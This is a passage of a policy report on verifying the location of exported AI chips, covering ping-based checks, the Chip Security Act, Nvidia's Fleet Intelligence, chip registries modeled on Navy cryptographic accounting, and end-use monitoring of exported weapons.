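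Network congestion is less of a problem for an honest owner than it seems, because only the fastest reply counts. A data center in Kuala Lumpur can try again at four in the morning, when the network is quiet, and needs to succeed only once per checking period. Retrying does not help a chip on Hainan, because its replies will always take at least 13 milliseconds. A chip that fails for weeks is a good candidate for inspection, though the regulator should first check whether nearby chips are failing too.

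A smuggler can't hide a chip in China by having a computer in Singapore receive the challenge and forward it, because the forwarded message still has to make the whole trip. Copying the chip's secret key to the Singapore computer does defeat the test, because that computer can then answer the challenge itself, and the response time reflects the distance to it instead of to the chip.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying a GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. The fingerprint is a set of measurable characteristics that differ slightly between chips of the same model. Extracting a key would gain an attacker nothing, because the verifier would no longer rely on it. The proof of concept recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

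That result comes from small-scale tests, and "up to" means it was the best one. Even 50 correct identifications in a row would be consistent with an error rate of nearly 6 percent, or almost 60,000 mistakes among a million chips. Researchers would also need to show that a fingerprint survives years of heat and heavy use, and that another computer cannot imitate it from a recording. The idea is worth funding because it deals with the ping's worst weakness, but regulators can't rely on it yet.

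### How CSET compared the methods

The most thorough public assessment of location verification methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen judged each method by four criteria, roughly defined here: verifiability (a regulator can confirm the result), accuracy (the result is precise enough to use), security (the chip's holder can't easily fake the result) and repeatability (the check can be repeated later).

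*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes a comparison of physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and that the other methods all fell short on security. GPS, for example, can place a device within a few meters, but IAPS notes that someone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data center.

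CSET prefers a centralized ping system, with physical inspections following up on suspicious results. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would catch per dollar, and inspections never caught more than pings. This is fairly strong evidence for using pings first, although the number of scenarios matters less than the assumptions they share. For example, if smugglers learned to copy keys cheaply, pings would catch far fewer chips for the same money.

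CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's description is more plausible. Split among 500 landmarks, $1 million is $2,000 each for the whole period, which leaves nothing for writing and testing firmware for each chip model or investigating failures. IAPS may have had a smaller network in mind, because its simplest version checks only that a chip is outside certain countries, but even then the firmware and investigations would probably cost more than the servers.

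Whether the money is well spent depends partly on how much smuggling there is. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise stresses the uncertainty, because researchers know only about the schemes that came to light and must guess how many did not. With 50,000 smuggled chips known to investigators, the true total would be 100,000 if half of all smuggled chips went undetected and 500,000 if 90 percent did.

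CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, though Feldgoise calls the deterrent effect unknowable. CSET also warns that the checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably tell nearby data centers apart. A smuggler could move chips from an approved building to a warehouse across town and pass every check until the chips left the region. Pings also do not show who is using a chip.

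CSET recommends letting companies first choose their own location verification methods, with BIS deciding after a testing period whether to make one compulsory. Trials make sense for a system that nobody has run at this scale, but they should have a fixed end. Otherwise, chip companies could experiment indefinitely, much as the Pentagon bought TPMs for a decade without making much use of attestation.

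CSET's other main recommendation is to make one organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after the chip changes hands. Otherwise a distributor could blame the reseller, and the reseller could claim to have sold the chip in good faith. The responsible organization could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the landmarks, because a company that designs AI chips would have a conflict of interest in reporting on its own customers.

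### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covers the advanced chips and systems that BIS classifies under export control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The Commerce Department would also have to study additional security methods, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

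The Chip Security Act's central requirement is a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism does not have to be in the chip, so the Act could take effect without adding a location function to any chip. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists regular on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep secure control of their chips, pings to a landmark server, and other methods that the Commerce Department approves.

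The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law. That wording favors pings and inspections, because chip fingerprints and purpose-built hardware are unlikely to be ready in time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. The objection is sound, because a company that knows the date of an audit can borrow or rent chips to fill its empty racks.

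The bill also says that nobody may read it as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside an approved area.) The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says the Act explicitly forbids these mechanisms, but the passage it quotes says only that the Act does not require them. A company could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law. The group's claim that companies, not the government, would hold the location data is better supported.

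Supporters have been trying to pass the Act as part of the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026) submitted an amendment that would add chip security provisions to the House version, beginning with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. In July, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) shared a news report, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, that the Act would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate version. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

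Lawmakers were still arguing about the chip provisions in November. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for leaving them out to protect the American chip industry. Rehman wrote on November 18 that negotiations were continuing and that the final text was due in December. At the start of December, the Act was still not law, and its best chance of passing was as part of the defense bill.

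### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview that Newsroom America summarized in November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this".

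Foster supports the bill, had nothing in writing, and was describing private conversations. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account. But the account is plausible, because the basic method needs little more than a signed message and a clock. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, either. Nvidia may be able to add location checks to its own chips while a smaller member of the association cannot, and a company can know how to build a feature without knowing whether smugglers can defeat it. "Untested" is fair, at least for a system covering hundreds of thousands of chips with hostile owners, but "infeasible" is much harder to defend.

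Some companies have broken with the association by signing a letter backing the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026). One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks to other businesses and might gain customers if the bill became law.

*Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that compulsory location features could make American chips less secure. The risk depends on the design. Nvidia's recent data center GPUs can already sign reports, so signing one more random number adds little risk. Software with broad access to every server in a data center is a much more attractive target, and so is a central database of where the world's AI chips are.

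Foster plans to go further next year by introducing a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU. This requirement would be closer to offline licensing than to location verification, and the Act's disclaimer would not cover it.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a free, optional service that lets data center operators monitor the condition of their GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server to send data about the GPUs to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can see what it does. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that the software only monitors, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off GPUs found in China.

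Nvidia has since made monitoring less optional. In early November 2026, it was requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join a monitoring program before they could become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs and that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

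Voltgrid News noted that the announcement left out the start date, the chip models and the consequences for a company that refuses. The 100,000 GPUs are also only about half of one percent of the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a figure Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Most of these GPUs belong to customers who volunteered, a group unlikely to include smugglers.

The requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could avoid it by using a different front, such as a university or a trading company. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips that reached China through universities and through transshipment in Southeast Asia.

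### What host-installed software can prove

The Fleet Intelligence agent runs on the server's main processor, which the operator controls, so the operator can remove it, feed it false data or write a program that imitates it. Publishing the agent's code reassures customers, but it also shows a cheating operator exactly what a normal report looks like. Fleet Intelligence therefore needs signed attestation reports from the GPU itself. According to Nvidia's installation guide, the tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs. It runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation.

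Suppose a Malaysian neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and secretly sends 2,000 of them to China. If they are H100s, the operator could have the servers in Malaysia report 2,000 extra serial numbers and plausible temperatures. If they are Blackwell GPUs, the operator cannot invent the missing reports, because each report needs a particular chip's signature. It would have to extract the chips' signing keys, or have the GPUs in China sign the reports and relay them through Malaysia.

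Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and server data to estimate location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If the service times only its messages to the agent, the timing shows where the agent is, but the GPU can be anywhere. If the GPU has to sign the timed message, the relay through Malaysia will add a detectable delay. A regulator should require this signature before accepting the tool's results as evidence of location.

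The tool makes it easier for an honest operator to prepare for a BIS audit. It is also a real obstacle to a careless or lightly motivated cheat, because 2,000 missing GPUs would show up in the records. It offers much less against an operator willing to rewrite the agent on H100 servers or extract keys from newer ones, and it cannot detect a GPU whose owner never installed the tool. Nvidia also both runs the service and sells the chips, which is the conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

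### The Senate hearing of December 3

*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) recounts that in May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. At the December hearing, he acknowledged the smuggling and said that the supply chain had "sources of leakages". Nvidia can therefore no longer argue that location checks would solve a problem that doesn't exist.

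Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that news reports had linked to possible diversion. In his written testimony, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. He offered to share information with the government but did not endorse the Chip Security Act in the statement. A record of timed and signed replies from Megaspeed's GPUs would have been useful evidence of whether chips had been diverted.

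The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks would not address this use, because the chips are where their owners say they are.

In November, BIS issued rules on remote access that require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Nvidia has said it will apply them worldwide. To enforce the rules, BIS will need to know who rents the chips, which it can learn only from the cloud companies' customer records.

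## Accounting for cryptographic equipment as a model for an AI chip registry

A location check works only on chips that a regulator knows about. To notice that a chip has stopped responding, the regulator needs a list of existing chips and who is supposed to have each one. Several researchers have proposed such a registry for AI chips. The US government has kept similar records of its cryptographic equipment for decades.

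The closest equivalent to an AI chip in those records is the controlled cryptographic item. This is secure communications equipment, such as an encrypting radio, that the government tracks individually even though it is unclassified without its key. DSCA puts communications security devices in general into this category.

### Who keeps the records

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Security* (2021) requires every part of the department to account for cryptographic equipment under instructions from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets rules for the government's most sensitive systems. Central offices of record keep the master lists, and the NSA runs a National Office of Record that oversees these offices. The NSA also audits the accounts under its own central office, and another agency checks contractors' accounts during security reviews.

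Under the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017), a local unit such as a ship guards its cryptographic equipment, and a central office keeps a record of what the unit should have. An item's accounting code determines how closely the office tracks it. Under code 1, the office tracks the item by serial number from production to destruction. Under code 2, it tracks only quantities, and under code 4, the local unit keeps count after the first receipt.

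An item's accounting code does not depend on whether the item is classified, so an unclassified item can have the strictest code. A chip registry would also need to set its tracking rules independently of secrecy, because AI chips are commercial products and the reason to track them is what they can do.

### One device from factory to destruction

Suppose a manufacturer finishes a KG-84A, a device that encrypts data, and gives it serial number 4417 and accounting code 1. When the device goes to a ship, the sender fills in a transfer report and the recipient signs for the device. The central record then lists number 4417 in the ship's account. The Navy wants a continuous chain of these receipts so someone is always accountable for the device.

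On the ship, that person is the account manager, whom the commanding officer appoints in writing. The manager must be in the military or the civil service, and has an alternate who is equally responsible. The radio room signs a local custody form when it takes the device. If number 4417 later needs repair at a depot, the trip requires new receipts each way.

The manager also has to show periodically that the device is still there. The previous manual, the Naval Communications Security Material System's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2010), refers to an inventory every six months. If the device is missing, the manager must report it immediately so that the authorities can decide whether an adversary might have it. If an unrecorded device turns up, the manager files a possession report, which brings it into the system even though its receipts are missing.

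At the end of a cryptographic device's life, someone destroys it in front of a witness with the right clearance, and the destruction report closes its record. The Navy warns that people who break the rules can face prosecution under the espionage laws.

Accounting for equipment this way takes a lot of work. In 2012 the government created a lighter category for some equipment, and CNSS's *Cryptographic High Value Products* (2012) describes the difference as a lower administrative burden. A chip registry should also limit the work by starting with data center accelerators and leaving out gaming cards, at least until smugglers begin buying those cards in bulk.

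### John Walker and the limits of counting

This system relied on people such as John Walker, a Navy communications specialist. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024) recounts that Walker sold secrets to the Soviet Union for 18 years, at first while serving as a custodian of cryptographic material, and made an estimated $1 million. He sold cryptographic material from at least 1967 until he retired in 1976, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. The other key member of the spy ring was his friend Jerry Whitworth, also a former Navy communications specialist. The FBI arrested both men in May 1985, along with Walker's brother and son.

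The Soviets needed both a machine and its keys to read American messages. In January 1968, North Korea captured the spy ship USS Pueblo, which was carrying a KW-7, the code machine US forces used most widely. The Navy knew about that loss but, as the U.S. Naval Institute points out, did not know that Walker was giving the Soviets the key lists. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that Walker's spying had enabled the Soviet Union to make significant gains in naval warfare, according to USNI News (2014).

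An inventory could not have caught John Walker's copying, because he could put the original key list back. Schneier (2009), in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reproduces the abstract of Army Major Laura Heath's 2001 thesis on one of the systems Walker compromised. Heath found that the Navy's audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory". She also found that far too many people had access to the keys, background checks were cursory, and so many organizations shared responsibility for security that there were gaps between them.

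Counting should work better for AI chips than for cryptographic material that someone can photograph and return, because a stolen chip will be missing from the inventory. However, someone can copy a chip's secret key without changing the count.

Chips may change hands several times, so Heath's point about divided responsibility applies directly to them and supports CSET's recommendation to make one organization responsible for tracking them.

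Walker's former wife alerted the FBI after the ring had operated for 17 years, according to Station HYPO, a naval history site. No audit had exposed him. A chip registry could therefore include a reward for reporting diverted chips, which would cost little compared with the chips themselves. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers whistleblower programs likely to be effective, though the Walker case shows that a regulator might wait many years for a tip.

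### The aircraft on Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E surveillance aircraft over the South China Sea. The damaged EP-3E landed on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017) reproduces the secret report that a Navy and NSA team completed in July 2001.

The crew threw an estimated 95 percent of the sensitive keys and codebooks out of the aircraft. They erased the keys in 16 cryptographic devices but left the hardware on board without destroying it. They also left some paper keys and codebooks that they had torn up by hand, and investigators later found that China had kept some of the pieces.

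The NSA replaced all but one of the exposed keys within 15 hours of the landing. China could have read some American messages from March 31 and April 1 if it had recorded them and reassembled the torn keys. But there was little traffic that weekend, and most of the exposed messages were low-level reports that soon went out of date.

The exception was a worldwide key that confirms GPS signals are authentic. It had 250,000 users, and nobody had ever replaced it everywhere at once. Replacing it took 11 days, during which China might have been able to mislead GPS users, although the assessment found no sign that it did. Planners had learned from earlier operations in Europe to distribute replacement keys in advance.

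The assessment rated the damage from the lost cryptographic equipment as low and attributed this to how the NSA designs such equipment. Designers assume that an enemy will eventually get each device, so they make the secrecy of messages depend on a key that normally changes every day. The NSA was partly judging its own work, but the low rating is believable because the same report severely criticizes other parts of the mission. The aircraft's eavesdropping equipment had no comparable protection, and the report rated the damage to tactical eavesdropping on China as medium.

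The accounting worked much less well than the key changes. Investigators had trouble getting an accurate list of the cryptographic material on board. The aircraft carried nearly a month's worth of keys that it did not need for the flight. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) adds that the crew had kept no comprehensive inventory of classified material, so investigators had to rely on the crew's memories. Parts of KG-84 devices had appeared on internet auction sites before the collision.

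### What a chip registry would record

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and record it from fabrication to destruction. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. The minimum version would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

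The registry could easily start with six companies, but most of the risk lies elsewhere. In the Malaysian smuggling case, the shell company bought from a reseller, and the six companies might not have known where the chips went next. The registry would be much more useful once it included server makers, distributors and smaller cloud companies.

In Belfield's second phase, the registry would become a chain of custody. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every seller a reason to check its buyers. Auditors would inspect suppliers and data centers at random. Belfield argues that auditors would not need to check every chip, because anyone assembling enough chips for a leading training run would have to divert many of them.

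Ansari considers a registry possible in the near term and compares it to the accounting that nuclear inspectors do. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than uranium, because a data center can count its chips exactly, while a plant that processes uranium has to measure it in bulk, and small measurement errors add up. Customs data can already help investigators find suspicious flows of chips through third countries.

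A registry could list chips or data centers, which are fewer and much larger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors chips because developers are learning to spread training across many sites, and because hidden sites may be hard to find. Listing chips also lets investigators work out how many are unaccounted for. If 40,000 listed chips are not in any declared data center, somebody must be storing or using them elsewhere.

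### Using the foundry's own identifiers

Modern chips may already have suitable serial numbers. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a 2013 industry standard for an identifier that the foundry burns into tiny fuses before packaging. The identifier typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on the wafer. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

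The holder could spoil the number by burning more fuses, but could not change it to one of their choice without rebuilding part of the circuit. A spoiled number would itself make the chip suspicious. Designers who disable a chip's test functions to close off backdoors should therefore leave this number readable.

A list of these numbers is useful only if nobody can edit it undetected. Cankaya worries that a TSMC employee could delete records of smuggled chips from the company's database, and cites the detention of three people in Taiwan in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's manufacturing secrets. Cankaya proposes that TSMC publish a fingerprint of the list, made with a Merkle tree.

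Suppose the list contains four chips, A, B, C and D. TSMC hashes each number, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pair results together:

left = hash(hash(A), hash(B))

right = hash(hash(C), hash(D))

root = hash(left, right)

TSMC publishes only the root. If someone later deletes or changes chip C's entry, the list will no longer produce the published root. To prove that C was on the original list, TSMC can show an inspector the number for C, the hash of D and the left-hand result. The inspector can then recalculate the root without seeing the other numbers. Each doubling of the list adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a list of a million chips needs about 20 hashes.

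Publishing would cost almost nothing, and TSMC would not have to reveal how many chips it makes. The best time to publish is before a dispute, since a rival government would suspect a list that first appeared during one. The same technique already protects a public record of more than 2.5 billion website certificates.

TSMC very likely keeps such a list, but this is Cankaya's inference and the company has not confirmed it. If the list was already false when TSMC made the fingerprint, the fingerprint won't reveal that. The fingerprint also doesn't cover chips from other foundries, including China's, so a treaty would need equivalent records from them.

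Not every chip on a wafer becomes a finished product, because some fail testing and never leave the factory. If a plant produces a million chips and reports 20 percent as defective when the true figure is 19 percent, 10,000 working chips can disappear without anyone changing the registry. The registry would therefore need to record rejected chips as well as good ones.

### Resale, repair, scrapping and chips already sold

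Belfield's outline leaves many of the daily procedures open, but the Navy's rules suggest how to fill them in.

| Event | What the holder reports | How to check it | How a holder might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or resale | Chip numbers, both companies and the new site | The buyer confirms before the seller's responsibility ends | Sell to a shell company that confirms and then vanishes |
| Repair | The number of the chip sent away and of any replacement | The repairer signs for both | Claim that a missing chip is still in repair |
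| Scrapping | The chip's number and the date | An outsider reads the number and watches the destruction | Scrap broken chips under the numbers of working ones |
| Chips sold before the registry began | Every chip held on the starting date | Compare the list with sales records and inspect a sample | Leave chips off the list |

Cankaya cites research on having each company in the supply chain digitally sign the chip's number when it hands the chip over. This would stop a seller from forging a buyer's receipt, but a shell company could still provide a valid signature, so the registry would still have to check who the buyer is.

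Scrapping may be the easiest event to abuse, because an operator could list working chips among those it really retires, much as it could report sold chips as broken. Returning chips to the manufacturer would make this harder, because the manufacturer could read each chip's number before crediting the operator. Destruction has to include the processor itself, since a smuggler could move a working processor to a new circuit board.

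Registering the millions of chips already in use is a much larger job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners declare their existing chips, inspectors visit to confirm the count, and security cameras then help ensure the chips stay in place. Adding the Navy's possession report would help honest owners who bought chips second-hand and have no paperwork.

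A grace period for these reports would let some smugglers legitimize their stock, but it is probably still worth offering because every declared number can be traced to the last company that admits to having had the chip. Without one, owners with doubtful paperwork would have good reason to stay silent.

### Where AI chips differ from cryptographic equipment

| | Cryptographic equipment | AI chips |
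|---|---|---|
| Scale | 250,000 users for the GPS key | An estimated 20.2 million frontier chips |
| Owners | Mostly the government, with some contractors and allies | Mostly private companies, many of them foreign |
| Legal authority | Military orders, security clearances and contracts | Export licenses and contracts, which are hard to enforce abroad |
| Sanctions | Prosecution under the espionage laws | Fines, prosecution where a court can reach the holder, or loss of future supplies |
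| After a loss | New keys make the device useless for reading new messages | The chip keeps computing unless it needs fresh authorization |

A database can handle the difference in scale, but the people who use it will have more difficulty. If one record in 1,000 is wrong because of a typing error or a late report, a registry of 20.2 million chips will contain about 20,000 honest mistakes. If smugglers have also diverted 5,000 chips, four out of five discrepancies will have an innocent explanation. Automatic scanning would help, and so would starting with large transfers, where a single investigation can account for hundreds of chips.

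The weaker sanctions are a more serious problem. Belfield's main incentive is continued access to advanced chips, which should work well on a cloud company that needs the next generation but not on a smuggler who wants only one shipment.

The greatest difference between cryptographic equipment and AI chips is what revocation can achieve. The 16 devices on Hainan were valuable only with current secret keys, which the NSA could replace from thousands of kilometers away. Once the keys had changed, the devices could not decrypt new American messages. An AI chip's value is in its circuits. If 16 accelerators disappeared, the regulator could mark them as stolen and Nvidia could revoke their attestation certificates, but they could still train models. Only a chip that needs regular license renewals would lose its value similarly.

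A registry for chips without licenses therefore has to prevent losses or detect them soon enough to recover the chips. The Navy's accounting had to meet a much lower standard in 2001, when the inventory of the aircraft's contents was poor but the damage was still low.

### Which accounting rules transfer

Several of the Navy's rules would be easy to copy. Most advanced chips probably already have unique numbers. A single master list, receipts from both sides of every transfer and a named person responsible at each site would add paperwork but need no new technology. The Navy also generally forbids a unit from drawing material from two accounts. A similar rule would stop an operator from showing the same racks to an American registry and an allied one as if they were separate stocks.

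Other rules depend on a custodian who wants the records to be right. A ship's officer's inventory is good evidence because the officer would be in trouble for a missing device, but a company's inventory is weak evidence if the company has sold the missing chips. Attestation can replace part of the count, but the registry would have to rely on site visits for chips that cannot sign attestations or whose keys may have leaked.

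Using witnesses to confirm destruction raises the same problem. In the Navy, the witness and the account manager both answer to a commander who wants the device destroyed. If a dishonest data center supplied both people, they would answer to someone who wants the chip sold, so the registry should choose the witness.

The rule that losses must be reported promptly may be the hardest to transfer. A Navy custodian who quickly reports a missing device gives the NSA time to change the keys and limit the harm, but a data center operator who reports missing chips faces an investigation and perhaps a fine. The regulator could reduce the penalty for operators who report a loss within a few days and increase it sharply for those who wait for an auditor to find the loss.

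## Inspecting exported weapons and what inspecting AI chips would cost

A registry lists where chips should be, but someone still has to check that they are there. The US government has long made such checks on exported weapons. The Arms Export Control Act requires end-use monitoring, which means checking after export that a buyer still holds a weapon and uses it as agreed. The law requires only "reasonable assurance" of this, and only to the extent practicable.

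### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers weapons that companies sell abroad under an export license. *Transfer of Defense Articles* (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023), a congressional research report, puts licensed company sales at $153.7 billion in fiscal 2022 and government sales and grants at $51.9 billion, so Blue Lantern covers the larger trade.

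A Blue Lantern check usually starts with a warning sign, such as an unfamiliar middleman or an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business. Embassy staff may look into the buyer before the State Department approves a license, or visit after delivery. Because the checks target suspicious cases, their rate of unfavorable findings is a poor measure of how common diversion is overall.

Most Golden Sentry checks follow a fixed schedule, and how closely officials monitor a weapon depends on its type. Enhanced monitoring applies to the most sensitive items, such as advanced air-to-air missiles and certain night-vision devices. Officials normally have to check these by serial number within 90 days of delivery and again every year. Routine monitoring covers everything else, from tanks to helmets. Officials look at some of these items at least once a quarter, usually while visiting for another reason.

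Suppose a foreign depot should hold 200 missiles. The inspector takes the list of 200 serial numbers and looks for each missile, or for a record showing that the buyer fired, lost or destroyed it. The inspector has to start from the list because someone who only read the numbers on the shelf could easily overlook missing missiles. Checking the shelf against the list is also useful for finding missiles that nobody recorded.

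### The backlog in Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion, Golden Sentry had little to monitor in Ukraine. The Pentagon had authority to provide less than $2 billion in aid from fiscal 2016 to 2021, but by September 2023 the United States had planned more than $42 billion. GAO's *DOD Should Improve Data for Both Defense Article Delivery and End-Use Monitoring* (2024) reports that most American officials left the country in February 2022. The embassy reopened that August with a smaller staff, and security rules kept inspectors out of most areas beyond Kyiv.

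In December 2022 the Pentagon relaxed its rules for hostile environments, dropping the 90-day deadline and the required annual count. It also let selected Ukrainian officials report on their own weapons by video call, email and text message, and with barcode scanners the Pentagon supplied.

The DoD Inspector General (2024) reported in January 2024 that, as of June 2, 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion in enhanced-monitoring weapons, or 59 percent by value. By the end of May 2024, the backlog had fallen to 12 percent of the items, worth $200 million, even though the total value of the weapons had grown to $2.61 billion. In a December report, the DoD Inspector General (2024) attributed the drop to self-reporting and better inventory procedures.

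This is an improvement, but part of it came from accepting weaker evidence. The December report also notes discrepancies between Ukraine's inventories and the American database, and as of October 2023 the Pentagon had not formally evaluated whether the relaxed rules worked. Ukraine's self-reporting is still fairly credible because the country needs the weapons and wants more of them, whereas a chip smuggler has a motive to report falsely.

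An overdue inventory does not mean a weapon was stolen, and Reuters pointed out that the January audit did not try to determine whether any weapons had been diverted. Reported losses were small. The DoD Inspector General (2024) found in June that the two militaries had recorded $22.9 million in lost or destroyed enhanced-monitoring items between March 2022 and July 2023. However, defense officials told GAO that reports of battlefield losses often came late, so the true figure was probably higher.

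Some of the problems came from inaccurate or incomplete records, before any inspector could have visited. GAO found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine. In a separate program that buys new equipment for Ukraine, 56 of 118 cases had no delivery information. Defense One (2024) reported that by August 2024 the State Department had also authorized 217 transfers of American-made equipment to Ukraine by third countries, taking 12 days on average, and that defense officials were often unaware of them. AI chips change hands in a similar way, and an inspector with an outdated list cannot tell a legitimate resale from a theft.

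Israel may be the more worrying precedent because monitoring there was incomplete even before the war in Gaza. The Pentagon had records for 69 percent of the items that required enhanced monitoring before the war, but only 44 percent in November 2024, according to Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025). Investigators blamed staff shortages and changed conditions in Israel.

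### What the Commerce Department can check now

For AI chips, the equivalent of these programs is the end-use check by the Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) describes BIS as struggling in July 2026 to carry out even its existing checks, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, which has to pay for much more than visits. Avellar thinks even this would not be enough.

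The Megaspeed case shows what BIS does when it is suspicious. In September 2024 a BIS official visited the company's data center in Malaysia and found its Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Boxed equipment is a warning sign because a company can show it to an inspector and then ship it elsewhere. Over roughly the next nine months, Megaspeed bought about another $1 billion of Nvidia technology.

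BIS agents and Singaporean police made a second check in June 2025 and interviewed the chief executive, according to the Department of Justice (2026). The department then took over the criminal investigation. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month, but Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by Stanciuc (2026). As of December 1, 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* listed no public charges, and nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

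In October 2025, Nvidia told The New York Times that its own employees had just visited Megaspeed's facilities and "found no evidence of diversion". According to the Justice Department, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. Both statements could be true, but together they are a good reason not to leave inspections to the seller.

US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers could hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. This was the most useful clue, and finding it may not have required a visit, because an analyst can make the comparison from trade records and building plans. The same article mentions smugglers in other cases who took accelerators out of servers after an inspection, so one successful visit is not enough to show that the chips stay in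 place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also relies on companies to do some of the checking. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. That should catch some shell companies cheaply, but it does not send anyone to inspect the chips in person. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors to make visits, though no such system exists yet.

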